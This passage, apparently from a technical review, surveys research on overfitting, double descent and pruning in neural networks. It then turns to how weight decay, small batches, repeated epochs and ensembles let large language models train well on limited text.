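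A harder example had five points on a gentle curve on the left and 15 points on a faster wave on the right. No polynomial suited both halves. A polynomial of order 6 fitted the left half well but was not flexible enough for the right, while one of order 10 fitted the right half better but overfitted the left. Networks with up to 100 hidden units fitted both halves without much overfitting. Overfitting can therefore be local to one region of the data, whereas methods like weight decay control it across the whole model.

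This good behaviour depended on the training algorithm. On the same two-part curve, Caruana and colleagues ran ten trials with conjugate gradient, which uses information about the curvature of the loss to choose better steps. It reached a lower training error, but the networks overfitted, and even those of the best size were prone to it. The researchers' explanation is that ordinary gradient descent starts from small weights and needs many updates to build large ones, so it fits smooth functions first. Consistent with this, the conjugate-gradient networks typically ended with larger weights. However, the experiment covered only one artificial problem, and the two methods stopped at different training errors, so conjugate gradient may have done worse partly because it had fitted more of the noise.

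The main experiment covered seven tasks: pronouncing English text (the NETtalk dataset), two parity problems on strings of 7 and 12 bits, controlling a simulated robot arm, two sonar-modelling problems from a robot in a corridor, and steering a car from camera images. Each training set had 100 to 1,000 examples. The networks had 2 to 800 hidden units, or roughly 500 to 100,000 parameters. With early stopping, the oversized networks did worse than smaller ones on only three tasks, the two sonar problems and the steering, and the differences were so small that it took many runs to confirm them. A network slightly too small lost more accuracy than one far too large. Small networks could also overfit if trained too long, most clearly on NETtalk, so they needed early stopping too.

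To see why size mattered so little, Caruana and colleagues saved the best version of networks with 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 hidden units trained on NETtalk. They then trained an 800-unit network and, after each pass through the data, measured the squared difference between its predictions and those of each saved network. The large network came closest to the 10-unit network first, then to each larger one in turn. At the closest approach the differences were about 200 to 400, while each network's error against the true answers was about 1,600, so the networks' predictions were much closer to one another than to the true answers. If 50 units would have been ideal, early stopping can end the training of an 800-unit network when it behaves much like a 50-unit one.

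These results are good evidence of how early stopping protects a large network, but the conditions were more favourable than in practice. The best saved networks were picked using a large test set, whereas an engineer with a few hundred examples has to use a small validation set to decide when to stop training.

### The double descent curve

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) varied model size without early stopping and, in nearly every case, without penalising the weights. As the models grew, test error fell, rose to a peak where the model could only just fit every training example, then fell again. They named this pattern double descent, although physicists and statisticians had seen similar curves since about 1989.

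Their clearest case was a random-features model, a network whose hidden layer keeps its random starting weights while training changes only the output weights. Fitting it is linear regression, which has an exact solution. When many solutions fit the data perfectly, they chose the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. With 10,000 MNIST digits as training data, the test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model was no better than guessing. With many more features, its test error was lower than that of the best small model.

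They attributed the second fall to smoothness. More features give more ways to fit the data exactly, so the smallest coefficient vector that does so is smaller and usually gives a smoother curve. In an example with ten data points, going from 40 features to 4,000 cut the size of this vector, suitably scaled, from about 695 to 159.

The experiment on an ordinary network with one hidden layer used 4,000 digits and ten outputs. An exact fit was expected to need about one parameter per example per output, or 40,000, which a network reaches at about 50 hidden units. The peak appeared at that size, but the training procedure also changed there. Networks below that size started from the trained weights of a smaller network, with a step size that shrank over time, while those above it started from random weights and used a fixed step size. When the sweep was repeated with random starting weights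 throughout, the results were noisier but the same shape was still visible.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) varied the width of modern networks. ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, ranged from a very narrow version up to the usual 64 channels in its first layer. They also varied the width of a five-layer convolutional network and of transformers for translation. The image datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 small training photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. In some runs they replaced a share of the training labels with random wrong ones. They trained for up to 4,000 epochs, usually without weight decay or dropout, though many runs used shifted and mirrored images.

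| Data | Network | Added label noise | Peak as width grows | Peak as training continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | none | no, a plateau | no |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100 | Five-layer convolutional | none | yes | no |
| German–English and English–French text | Transformer | none | yes | no |

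Label noise made the peak higher and moved it towards larger networks. Data augmentation and extra training examples moved it the same way. Nakkiran and colleagues explain all three shifts with a quantity they call effective model complexity, the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches almost zero training error:

$$\mathrm{EMC} = \max\{\,n : \text{average training error on } n \text{ examples} \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

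They predict high test error when this number is close to the actual number of training examples. Harder data lower the number, so a larger network is needed to reach the same point. Their intuition is that a network at that point has essentially one way to fit the data, and forcing it to fit a few wrong labels spoils its predictions everywhere. A larger network has many ways to fit the data, and training can find one that fits the wrong labels with less damage. In support of this, they found that averaging five networks helped most near the peak, as expected if the errors there were mostly variance. But they chose ε = 0.1 by hand and could not say in advance how wide the range of high error would be, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

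### Longer training and more data

Effective model complexity also rises with training time, so a single network can pass through the range where test error peaks as it trains. On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, the test error of a large ResNet18 fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, then fell again. For medium-sized networks, test error fell and then rose, and early stopping was best. The smallest networks improved throughout training. In one case with 10% noise, the final error was below the first minimum, so stopping at the first rise would have produced a worse network.

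More data can also push a network into the zone where it can only just fit its training set. Some transformers translated worse after training on 18,000 sentence pairs than on 4,000, because they could fit the smaller set easily but could only just fit the larger one. Some convolutional networks did no better on CIFAR-10 when trained on four times as many images.

With ideal early stopping, most of these effects disappeared. Nakkiran and colleagues never saw extra data hurt performance in that case, and test error still peaked as width increased in only one setting, ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 without added noise. This probably explains why Caruana and colleagues, who stopped early, reported no such peak. Weight decay of a fixed strength was less reliable. A family of convolutional networks trained with a decay of 0.0005 still had a peak, and when Nakkiran and colleagues varied the decay from 0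 to 0.1 at a fixed network size, test error showed a similar double descent. A peak can therefore remain when the countermeasure is too weak, although in some linear models the optimal penalty removes it.

### A dispute about what counts as complexity

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) challenged the reported cases of double descent outside neural networks. Belkin and colleagues had found it in decision trees, which sort examples into groups called leaves and predict the average label in each. They increased the parameter count first by adding leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, then by averaging more and more full-grown trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. Adding leaves either lowered test error steadily or lowered it and then raised it, while adding trees only lowered it. The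 peak came from switching from adding leaves to adding trees, and they could move or remove it by switching earlier. They found the same for boosting, which adds small trees one after another to correct the remaining errors.

Linear regression on random features grows in two different ways as features are added. With more features than examples, the fit with the smallest coefficients is identical to a two-step procedure that first compresses the features into n directions, where n is the number of examples, and then fits n coefficients. Adding features beyond n leaves the number of fitted coefficients unchanged and only improves the directions. Curth and colleagues varied the number of coefficients and the number of spare features separately, and produced test error curves with a peak elsewhere, with several peaks or with none. For some of the models, test error fell a second time even though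 they never fitted the training data exactly.

They then replaced the parameter count with a measure of how much a model averages over its training labels. All these models predict with a weighted sum of the training labels. If s(x) is the list of weights for input x, the effective number of parameters over a set T of inputs is

$$p_T = \frac{n}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\lVert s(x)\rVert^2$$

Suppose there are 10,000 training examples and each leaf of a full-grown tree holds one. For a new input, the tree copies a single label, so the squared weights sum to 1 and the effective number is 10,000. If 100 such trees each copy a different label, every weight is 0.01, the squares sum to 0.01 and the effective number is 100. For a training input, every tree returns that example's own label, so the effective number stays at 10,000 however many trees there are. In all three examples, the test errors again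 formed U-shaped curves when plotted against the effective number for new inputs.

Curth and colleagues left deep networks as an open question. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extended their measure, the effective number of parameters, to these networks and again found that past the peak in test error, the number kept rising on the training data but fell on the test data. Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, respond with a measure that compares how a model represents different inputs. This measure rises as trees are added to a random forest, so by this measure the second fall in the forest's test error does come with growing complexity.

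Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. Allerbo and Schön measure the range of functions a model could produce, whereas Curth and colleagues measure the one it did produce. A bigger model can offer a wider range while training picks a smoother function from it, as Belkin and colleagues originally proposed. Wilson plots a ResNet-18 sweep beside a linear model with the same double descent, and makes the related point that larger models in the second descent can be more compressible. The criticism also applies less to Nakkiran and colleagues, who used one training recipe at every width within a sweep. Even so, the regression example shows that growth in one number can hide a change in what the extra parameters do.

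### Whether the peak appears in practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, doubt that explaining the double descent peak is worth much for its own sake. They note that well-regularised models are not expected to have one, and that published size sweeps for language models and vision transformers generally don't show it. They also warn that it is easy to invent an explanation after the fact. As a joke, they count the prime numbers among a network's rounded parameters and show that the count tracks test error through a double descent, although it predicts nothing else.

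They anticipate the objection that nobody can know beforehand which research will be useful. They answer that a noisy guess is better than a random one, and that researchers make such guesses whenever they choose a project. They also grant that double descent has been useful as a test of broader ideas. Someone who believes that test error follows a single U-shaped curve as a network grows will stop enlarging it at the first sign of overfitting, and may miss a larger network that performs better.

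Recent experiments support part of their case. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) tested networks with 2 to 10,000 hidden units on MNIST without explicit regularisation and found only a partial double descent, in which test error fell with width once the networks fitted the training data. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), the test error of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 did peak, at eight channels, near the point where they began to fit the training data. The same study's networks for 10,000 MNIST digits reached 100% training accuracy with 27,562 parameters, fewer than the 100,000 needed for one parameter per example per output. Getting every label right is easier than matching every target exactly, so a parameter count is a poor guide to where a classifier's peak will be. *How Width and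 Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) found that a peak emerged in a simplified kind of network as regularisation became weaker.

Overfitting can still harm large image generators. A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, which it learns to do by predicting the noise added to training images. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, trained such networks, with 29,000 to 240 million parameters, on 512 to 8,192 small greyscale photographs of faces. They gave each photograph m fixed samples of noise. Without regularisation, test error peaked and fell again as the networks grew, but it levelled off above its first minimum, so the best unregularised network was a fairly small one.

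Training still had its usual preference among exact fits, but here it led to the wrong function. Because each photograph appears with many noise samples, the training data specify very precisely how to turn a noisy image back into one of the training photographs. Large networks approach that solution, and so memorise the training set. In the simplified model that Urfin and colleagues solved mathematically, the error starts to rise when the parameter count is comparable to n, the number of images, but peaks only at around n × m, where m is the number of noise samples per image. In practice m can be about 2,000, since each pass through the data draws fresh noise. The peak is then at far more parameters than large generators have, so their error is still rising with size. Early stopping removed both the peak and the high plateau, and large networks then had the lowest test error.

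### Pruning and lottery tickets

Pruning removes many of a network's weights after training, often with little loss of accuracy. So a much smaller network can often represent the function that a large one learns. Practitioners commonly say that a network of that smaller size does worse when trained from scratch. If so, size helps mainly during training, by making a good function easier to find.

In 2019, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which complicates that conclusion. It holds that a large, randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork that, if trained alone, could match the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. To find one, the experimenter trains the large network, prunes it, resets the surviving weights to their starting values and trains again. Jeffares and van der Schaar judge that later experiments and theory strongly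 support the hypothesis. A small network can therefore train well if it has the right connections and starting weights, so having few weights is not in itself the obstacle.

But this procedure uses the trained large network to choose the connections, so the small network starts with some information about the data. Researchers have had limited success at finding such subnetworks before training, and the original method is sensitive to the training settings. These settings also affect comparisons with ordinary small networks, since those that suit the large network may work poorly for the small one. Pruning is therefore reasonable evidence that the final function does not need many of the weights, but weaker evidence that training needed them to find that function.

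Random-features models show that size can also change the final function. Training finds their best output weights exactly at every size, so a larger model has no optimisation advantage. Predictions still improve past the peak in test error because larger models can fit the training data exactly with a smoother function. Deep networks may benefit from both easier optimisation and smoother fits, and a plot of test error against width shows only the combined effect.

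### Reading a size sweep

A fair test of the practical claim would tune small and large networks equally hard. In their double descent sweeps, Nakkiran and colleagues deliberately used settings that needed no tuning for each experiment, and left most countermeasures off. Their results show that a larger network can do worse than a slightly smaller one when the training settings are fixed, which does not contradict the claim as stated.

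Using early stopping, Caruana and colleagues found large networks about as good as the best size on four of seven tasks and slightly worse on three. Strictly, those three results count against the claim, though adding another countermeasure might have closed the gap. Urfin and colleagues found that large networks did best when training stopped at the right time. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) concluded from experience with image data that larger models with early stopping are generally more likely to perform best, given enough accurately labelled examples, but it left open which size is best for small datasets. On this evidence, an engineer can reasonably start with a large network, but should check several sizes when the data are few or noisy.

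These experiments cannot settle whether countermeasures against overfitting explain generalisation, because changing a network's width changes several things at once. A wider network can represent more functions, usually fits its training data in fewer steps, and may respond differently to the same learning rate or weight decay. If test error falls as the network grows, weight decay could be controlling the extra capacity, or gradient descent could be finding smoother functions on its own, and the curve would look the same in either case.

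The sweeps rule out the simplest version of the claim that countermeasures explain why large networks generalise. The convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 had no weight decay, dropout, augmentation or early stopping, and still improved with width past the peak in test error, so those four countermeasures can't be the reason for that improvement. But the networks trained on batches of 128 images, so noise from small batches was present at every width. Finding out what each factor contributes requires experiments that keep the network the same and remove the factors one at a time.

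## Language-model experiments with little text and ample compute

Researchers have come closest to tuning small and large networks equally thoroughly in experiments with language models. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the usual classification loss, with the actual next token as the correct label. At a loss of 3.5, the geometric mean probability it gives that token is about 3%, and lowering the loss by 0.1 raises that probability by about a tenth.

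Developers usually choose a model's size with a rule from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. People call it the Chinchilla law, after a model from that study. It gives the loss of a model with N parameters after one pass over D tokens as

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of text, the second term is the loss added by too small a model, and the third is the loss added by too little text. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a bigger model has to be trained on less text. The best compromise is about 20 tokens per parameter. This resembles Widrow's ten examples per weight, but Widrow's rule protects against overfitting, while the Chinchilla rule divides limited computation between model size and training text when more text is always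 available.

That supply may not last. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining (the main stage of training, on general text) grows fourfold each year. They ask what a developer should do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. For 200 million tokens, the Chinchilla rule gives a model of 10 million parameters. Their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times as many, and they trained it on the same text for many epochs.

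### How much repeated text is worth

Most work on repetition starts from Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), who found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that the first few passes over a text are almost as useful as new text and that later ones add little. They replaced D in the Chinchilla law with an effective amount of text,

$$\hat D = U\left(1 + R^*\left(1-e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right)$$

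where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If R* is 15, for example, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of new text, 40 epochs are worth 14.9, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16.

In this formula, repeating data can become useless but never harmful. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff's group excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting it. Repetition can easily do harm, however. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained models on 10 to 100 million tokens, and the validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs, then rose while the training loss kept falling. Larger models reached the minimum sooner.

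The useful number of epochs depends on the model and the text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), repeated text loses much of its value after about four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, but only after 10 to 12 epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. On a scale where 1 means as good as new text and 0 means worthless, repeated text at five or ten tokens per parameter was worth about 0.6 with four epochs and at most 0.1 with eight. Larger datasets can also usefully be repeated more times, according to *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), which includes a proof for a form of linear regression. In that setting, repetition can at best multiply the value of the data by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of examples.

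Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, treated the harm as a separate cost. They trained hundreds of models, most with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 epochs. The simplest of their laws is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\big(U(1+R)\big)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

The third term counts repeated tokens as if they were new, but each repeat also adds a penalty proportional to the number of parameters per distinct token. A model with a billion parameters has ten per distinct token on a dataset of 100 million tokens and one on a dataset of a billion, so each repeat adds a penalty ten times as large on the smaller dataset. A version of the formula with three more constants fits better, and in it each repeat adds a larger penalty than the one before.

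The law from Lovelace and colleagues reverses earlier advice from Muennighoff and colleagues, who had recommended putting extra computation into smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues compared the two laws by training the model that each predicted to be best. With 500 million distinct tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the earlier law's model had 950 million parameters and was trained for seven epochs, reaching a perplexity of 19.3 (perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better). The new law's model had 2.2 billion parameters and reached 17.7 after three epochs.

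They traced the disagreement to the constants in the Chinchilla part of the earlier law, which came from Hoffmann's training runs rather than Muennighoff's. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff's single-epoch runs, which repeat no data. Refitting them raised the figure to 99% and brought the two analyses into agreement.

### Raising the weight decay

Kim and colleagues began with a weight decay of 0.1, the standard value since a 2020 recipe. As they trained a model with 300 million parameters for more epochs, its loss fell and then rose. They then tried other sizes, choosing the best learning rate and number of epochs for each. A tenfold increase in parameters improved the loss by less than 0.1, and the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. These results alone would reasonably suggest that the older advice was right and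 that the larger model was too big for its data.

Next they also tuned the weight decay, adjusting all three settings until no single change helped. The best weight decay was 8 to 32 times the standard value, and the loss now fell steadily as model size increased.

| Parameters | Best number of epochs | Best weight decay | Loss from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 | 3.78 |
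| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 | 3.60 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 | 3.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 | 3.47 |

The last column comes from the curve they fitted to the four results, with N in billions of parameters:

$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

For N = 0.3, N^1.02 is about 0.293, so the first term is 0.17 and the curve gives a loss of 3.60. The measured loss was 3.57, so the curve is only approximate. With an exponent near 1, doubling the parameters halves the part of the loss that a bigger model can still remove. With the Chinchilla law's exponent of 0.34, doubling them removes only about a fifth of that part.

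Kim and colleagues fitted the curve's three constants to only four points, so the estimated limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large model is less certain than the steady fall across the sizes they trained. To check how much the limit depends on chance, they estimated it with three different random seeds, and the results varied by no more than 0.02.

The weight decays in the table also overstate how much more regularisation the larger models needed. At each step, AdamW shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay, and the best learning rate was 0.003 for the two smaller models but 0.001 for the two larger ones. The shrinkage per step was therefore 0.24%, 0.48%, 0.32% and 0.32%, in order of size. All four models needed far more shrinkage than usual, but the amount did not rise steadily with size.

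This is good evidence for the practical claim, because every size had its own thorough search. It also gives the explanatory claim some support. Both recipes had tuned learning rates and numbers of epochs, so the strength of the weight decay determined whether extra parameters helped or hurt. But the standard recipe already included some weight decay and a well-chosen stopping point, so the experiment compares weak countermeasures with strong ones. It doesn't show how well the largest model would have done with none.

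Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P, the constant in their overfitting penalty, by about 70%. With a single epoch, however, so all the text was new, the models with strong decay had a higher loss at every compute budget. Liu and colleagues found that dropout has a similar drawback in single-epoch training.

Strong decay therefore helps only after enough repetition. With 250 million distinct tokens, the law predicted that strong decay would begin to outperform standard decay at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. At roughly three times that budget, the model chosen for strong decay reached a perplexity of 20.3, against 23.1 for the one chosen for standard decay. With 500 million tokens and the same budget, the two performed about equally, at 18.8 for strong decay and 18.5 for standard. Lovelace and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size for both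 decays, so strong decay's worse single-epoch results may be partly due to settings that better suited the standard value of 0.1.

### Smaller batches, new sequences and masked words

Noise from small batches can also restrain a large model. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) tested this on a billion distinct tokens, tuning the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs separately for each batch size. Kim and colleagues had chosen their batch size in a single-pass test and kept it fixed. For all three model sizes Min tested, the best batch was about 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens, while public recipes for models of similar size use 512 to 2,048 sequences.

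| Parameters | Lowest loss, batches of 512 | Lowest loss, batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 153 million | 3.416 | 3.332 |
| 474 million | 3.136 | 3.093 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.124 | 2.977 |

With the ordinary batch size of 512, increasing the parameters from 474 million to 1.5 billion lowered the loss by only 0.012, even though Min had tuned the weight decay for both models. With batches of 64, the same increase lowered the loss by 0.116.

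Late in training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a lower training loss but a higher validation loss with batches of 512 sequences than with batches of 64. Slow optimisation therefore can't explain the worse validation loss. Min suggests that the noise from small batches acted as regularisation. Very small batches, of 16 sequences, failed because the model took many more steps and overfitted the training text.

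Weight decay mattered less at the better batch size, 64. There, the decay that was best in the first epoch, 0.3, stayed best until the loss stopped improving, whereas with batches of 512 it was important to tune the decay. Small batches and weight decay seem to be partial substitutes, much like early stopping and an L2 penalty in linear regression.

The order of the text and the way it was cut into sequences also affected the loss. Kim and colleagues had shown their models the same sequences in the same order in every epoch. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a batch size of 512, this gave a loss of 3.205. Shuffling the sequences between epochs lowered it to 3.124, and cutting the documents into new sequences each epoch lowered it to 3.064. At a batch size of 64, the three losses were 3.011, 2.977 and 2.971.

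Min then made the model use the same table of weights to read and produce tokens, and applied weight decay to that table. This brought the loss to 3.030 with the larger batch and 2.946 with the smaller one. As Min added these countermeasures, the smaller batch's advantage shrank from 0.147 to 0.084, presumably because less overfitting remained for its noise to prevent. Most of these options exist in open training code, though developers combine them inconsistently.

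Weak regularisation also explains most of the advantage that two 2025 studies reported for diffusion language models over ordinary, autoregressive ones on repeated text. A diffusion model learns to fill in tokens masked at random, whereas an autoregressive model predicts each token from the ones before it. The two studies used a weight decay of only 0.1 for both kinds.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens with models of 257 million parameters. At the standard decay, the diffusion model had a lower loss than the ordinary model (3.60 against 3.88). Strong decay lowered the ordinary model's loss to 3.42 and the diffusion model's to 3.48. Since a diffusion model's reported loss is an upper limit on its true loss, this result is best read as a tie. Results at two other sizes were similar. The diffusion model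 used the decay tuned for the ordinary model, so it might improve a little further with decay tuned for it.

Xu and colleagues then borrowed the masking for ordinary models. At each training step, the model predicts the next token once from the original text x and once from a copy x̃ with some tokens hidden, and training minimises

$$L(x) + \lambda L(\tilde x)$$

where λ is here the weight given to the masked copy. This takes about twice the computation per step but changes nothing about how the finished model runs. Added to strong weight decay, it lowered the validation loss with every random seed at all five sizes, by about 0.006 for a model of 72 million parameters and 0.03 for one of 1.4 billion (from 3.347 to 3.317). The places where it helped most tended to have a common next token after unusual text, such as a rare name or a mixture of scripts. That fits the idea that masking makes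 it harder to rely on memorised contexts.

They estimate that the gain from masking is worth 1.28 to 1.34 times as much distinct text, for datasets of 200 to 400 million tokens. The estimate compares the limits for infinitely large models with and without masking, but takes those limits from different types of curve. On their curve for infinitely large models without masking, a reduction of 0.03 at 100 million tokens is worth only about 8% more text. The estimate of 1.28 to 1.34 therefore seems to depend heavily on extrapolation.

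### Ensembles against a single larger model

With unlimited computation, a developer can also train an ensemble instead of one bigger model. Kim and colleagues trained models of 300 million parameters that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the text. An ensemble of three, with 900 million parameters in total, had a lower loss than the 3.43 estimated for a single model of infinite size. With K models, the ensemble's loss exceeded its limit of 3.34 by an amount roughly proportional to 1/K.

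The best settings for members of a large ensemble differed from the best settings for a single model. Members that trained for more epochs with less weight decay did worse alone but lowered the limit to 3.27. One explanation comes from a mathematical model by Yang and colleagues, in which the part of the error that all members share levels off as training continues, while the part that differs between members keeps growing. Averaging reduces only the part that differs, so a large ensemble can do well even if each member has overfitted somewhat. They derived this for a simplified kind of network with as many parameters as training examples, so it is at most a rough guide to language models.

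Model size still matters with averaging. The estimated loss for infinitely many 150-million-parameter models was higher than 3.43, probably because small models share errors that averaging can't remove. This limit fell as the models grew, and Kim and colleagues put the loss for infinitely many infinitely large models at 3.17. The best loss with standard weight decay was 3.75.

They converted these losses into savings of data by repeating the experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. Suppose two recipes have losses of E + A₁/D^α and E + A₂/D^α after training on D distinct tokens. The first recipe matches the second when it has D′ tokens, where

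$$\frac{D'}{D} = \left(\frac{A_1}{A_2}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

so the saving is the same for every D. The fitted exponents were 0.23 to 0.24 and the values of E were close to one another, which is why Kim and colleagues expect the saving to persist with more text. At 200 million tokens, the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. Because the exponent is small, this large saving corresponds to removing only about a third of the loss above the floor E.

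The factor of 5.17 relies on extrapolating to infinitely many ensemble members, each infinitely large, but the gains are large even without extrapolation. The best ensemble actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, saved a factor of 3.75. For single models, the factor was 2.29 at the estimated limit and 2.09 for the largest model trained.

Yang and colleagues compared an ensemble with one larger model that could use the same computation. On 100 million tokens, an average of four models had a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width. However, they compared the two over the same length of training, and larger models overfit sooner, so the wider model may already have passed its lowest loss.

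*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) includes a comparison in which more text is available. Two models of 371 million parameters, averaged together, had a loss of 0.5594 per byte, compared with 0.5650 for a single model of 759 million trained on the same text. But a model of 598 million parameters, which read about a quarter more text for nearly the same total computation, tied with the pair. The models were at different stages of their training schedules, which makes the comparison less clear. Still, it suggests that ensembles have the clearest advantage when a developer can't get more text.

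Kim and colleagues used a form of distillation to avoid running every member of an ensemble for each token. They generated new text, without a prompt, using an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models with a loss of 3.32, then trained a fresh 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained in the ordinary way, and so kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over that model.

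More surprisingly, a new 300-million-parameter model trained to copy a single model of the same size could outperform it. The student's loss was about 3.43, roughly equal to the limit for infinitely large single models. One theory is that the student combines what the teacher learned with what it learns from its own random start, which makes the procedure an implicit form of ensembling. These results complicate the practical claim, since a good training procedure can improve a small model a great deal. But the best small model still had to be trained to copy a larger ensemble.

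Slowrun, a public benchmark from the company Q Labs, fixes the training text at 100 million tokens and ranks methods by validation loss, with no limit on computation. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) entered a heavily regularised model of 1.8 billion parameters. They built an ensemble from one long run by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate and saving a copy of the weights at the end of each cycle, instead of training each member from scratch. After the first few cycles, they also trained each new copy to imitate the one before it. Finally, they used a small set of held-out text to choose how much each copy should count in the average.

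| Method | Total epochs | Validation loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight independent models, plain average | 256 | 3.048 | about 10 |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | about 12 |
| q0, longer training | 960 | 2.987 | about 12.9 |

The last column shows how many times more text the benchmark's much simpler baseline would need to do as well. A plain average of strongly regularised models already achieved most of the 12.9-fold saving in text. The new method's clearer advantage is in computation, because it matched the plain average after about 56 epochs instead of 256. Its best result used all 128 saved copies, although 16 did nearly as well.

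### Larger models, other tasks and training time

Nearly all the models in these experiments had fewer than 2 billion parameters, although Lovelace and colleagues trained a few with up to 5 billion to test their law. Most of the datasets had between 50 million and a few billion distinct tokens, whereas the largest commercial models are trained on trillions.

Predictions beyond that range depend on the form of the curve. The Chinchilla law adds separate terms for size and data, so it implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for models of every size. Xu and colleagues found that large models gained more from extra text than small ones, and proposed a law that links the two terms. They fitted both laws, each with five constants, to results with up to 300 million tokens, then predicted the results with 400 million. The typical error was 0.006 for the linked law and 0.031 for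 the Chinchilla law.

Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, extrapolate much further. Their law combines an overfitting penalty of the kind Lovelace and colleagues use with a term for ensembles. For 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ operations, it gives an ensemble with about 7,000 times as many parameters as the Chinchilla rule gives. They report that their formula for choosing settings such as weight decay still gives settings close to the best at 16 times the computation used to fit it. This is a useful check, but it covers only a tiny part of the extrapolation to a quadrillion parameters.

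Most of these studies use validation loss to measure success, and evidence from other tests is more limited. Kim and colleagues tested their models on three question-answering benchmarks only after choosing their recipes, which makes the benchmarks a fair check. Their best ensemble beat the best model with standard weight decay by 9% on average. In Slowrun, q0 averaged 66.0% accuracy on the same three benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for the plain ensemble, with standard errors of 1.0 to 1.3 points on each benchmark.

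Xu and colleagues report that masking raised accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 45% to 55%. Guessing would be expected to score 50%, so both models were too weak for the gain to provide much evidence about reading comprehension.

The approach seems to work on data other than web text. In *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026) applied one repeated-data recipe to molecules, DNA and crystal structures. Single training runs matched baseline models that had up to 56 times as much distinct data for molecules and 24 times as much for the other two.

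Extra weight decay did not help, however, when Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Smaller batches, repeated data and an ensemble of eight models raised the average score on three mathematics tests from 30.6% to 40.6%. Ordinary training on the full 73 billion tokens reached 39.2%, but that run kept the original settings and might also have improved with smaller batches.

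Training time may be the hardest limit to remove. Small batches need many steps, and each step can start only after the previous one finishes. Min extrapolated the results to a model of 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion distinct tokens, and estimated that the best recipe would take about 214 epochs, or 340 million steps. At 2.1 seconds per step on 6,144 Nvidia H100 chips, training would take 22.6 years. Min calls the figure illustrative because it lies far beyond any measurement. More chips could shorten each step only up to a point. A developer with a deadline would therefore have to use larger batches, where the choice of weight decay matters more.

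## Experiments that switch the countermeasures off

The experiments by Kim and colleagues do not show how well a large network would do without any countermeasures. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) had already tested this with image classifiers in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They kept each network and its training algorithm the same, switched augmentation, weight decay and dropout on and off, and measured accuracy on new images. Their better-known experiment used data with no pattern to learn.

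### Fitting random labels

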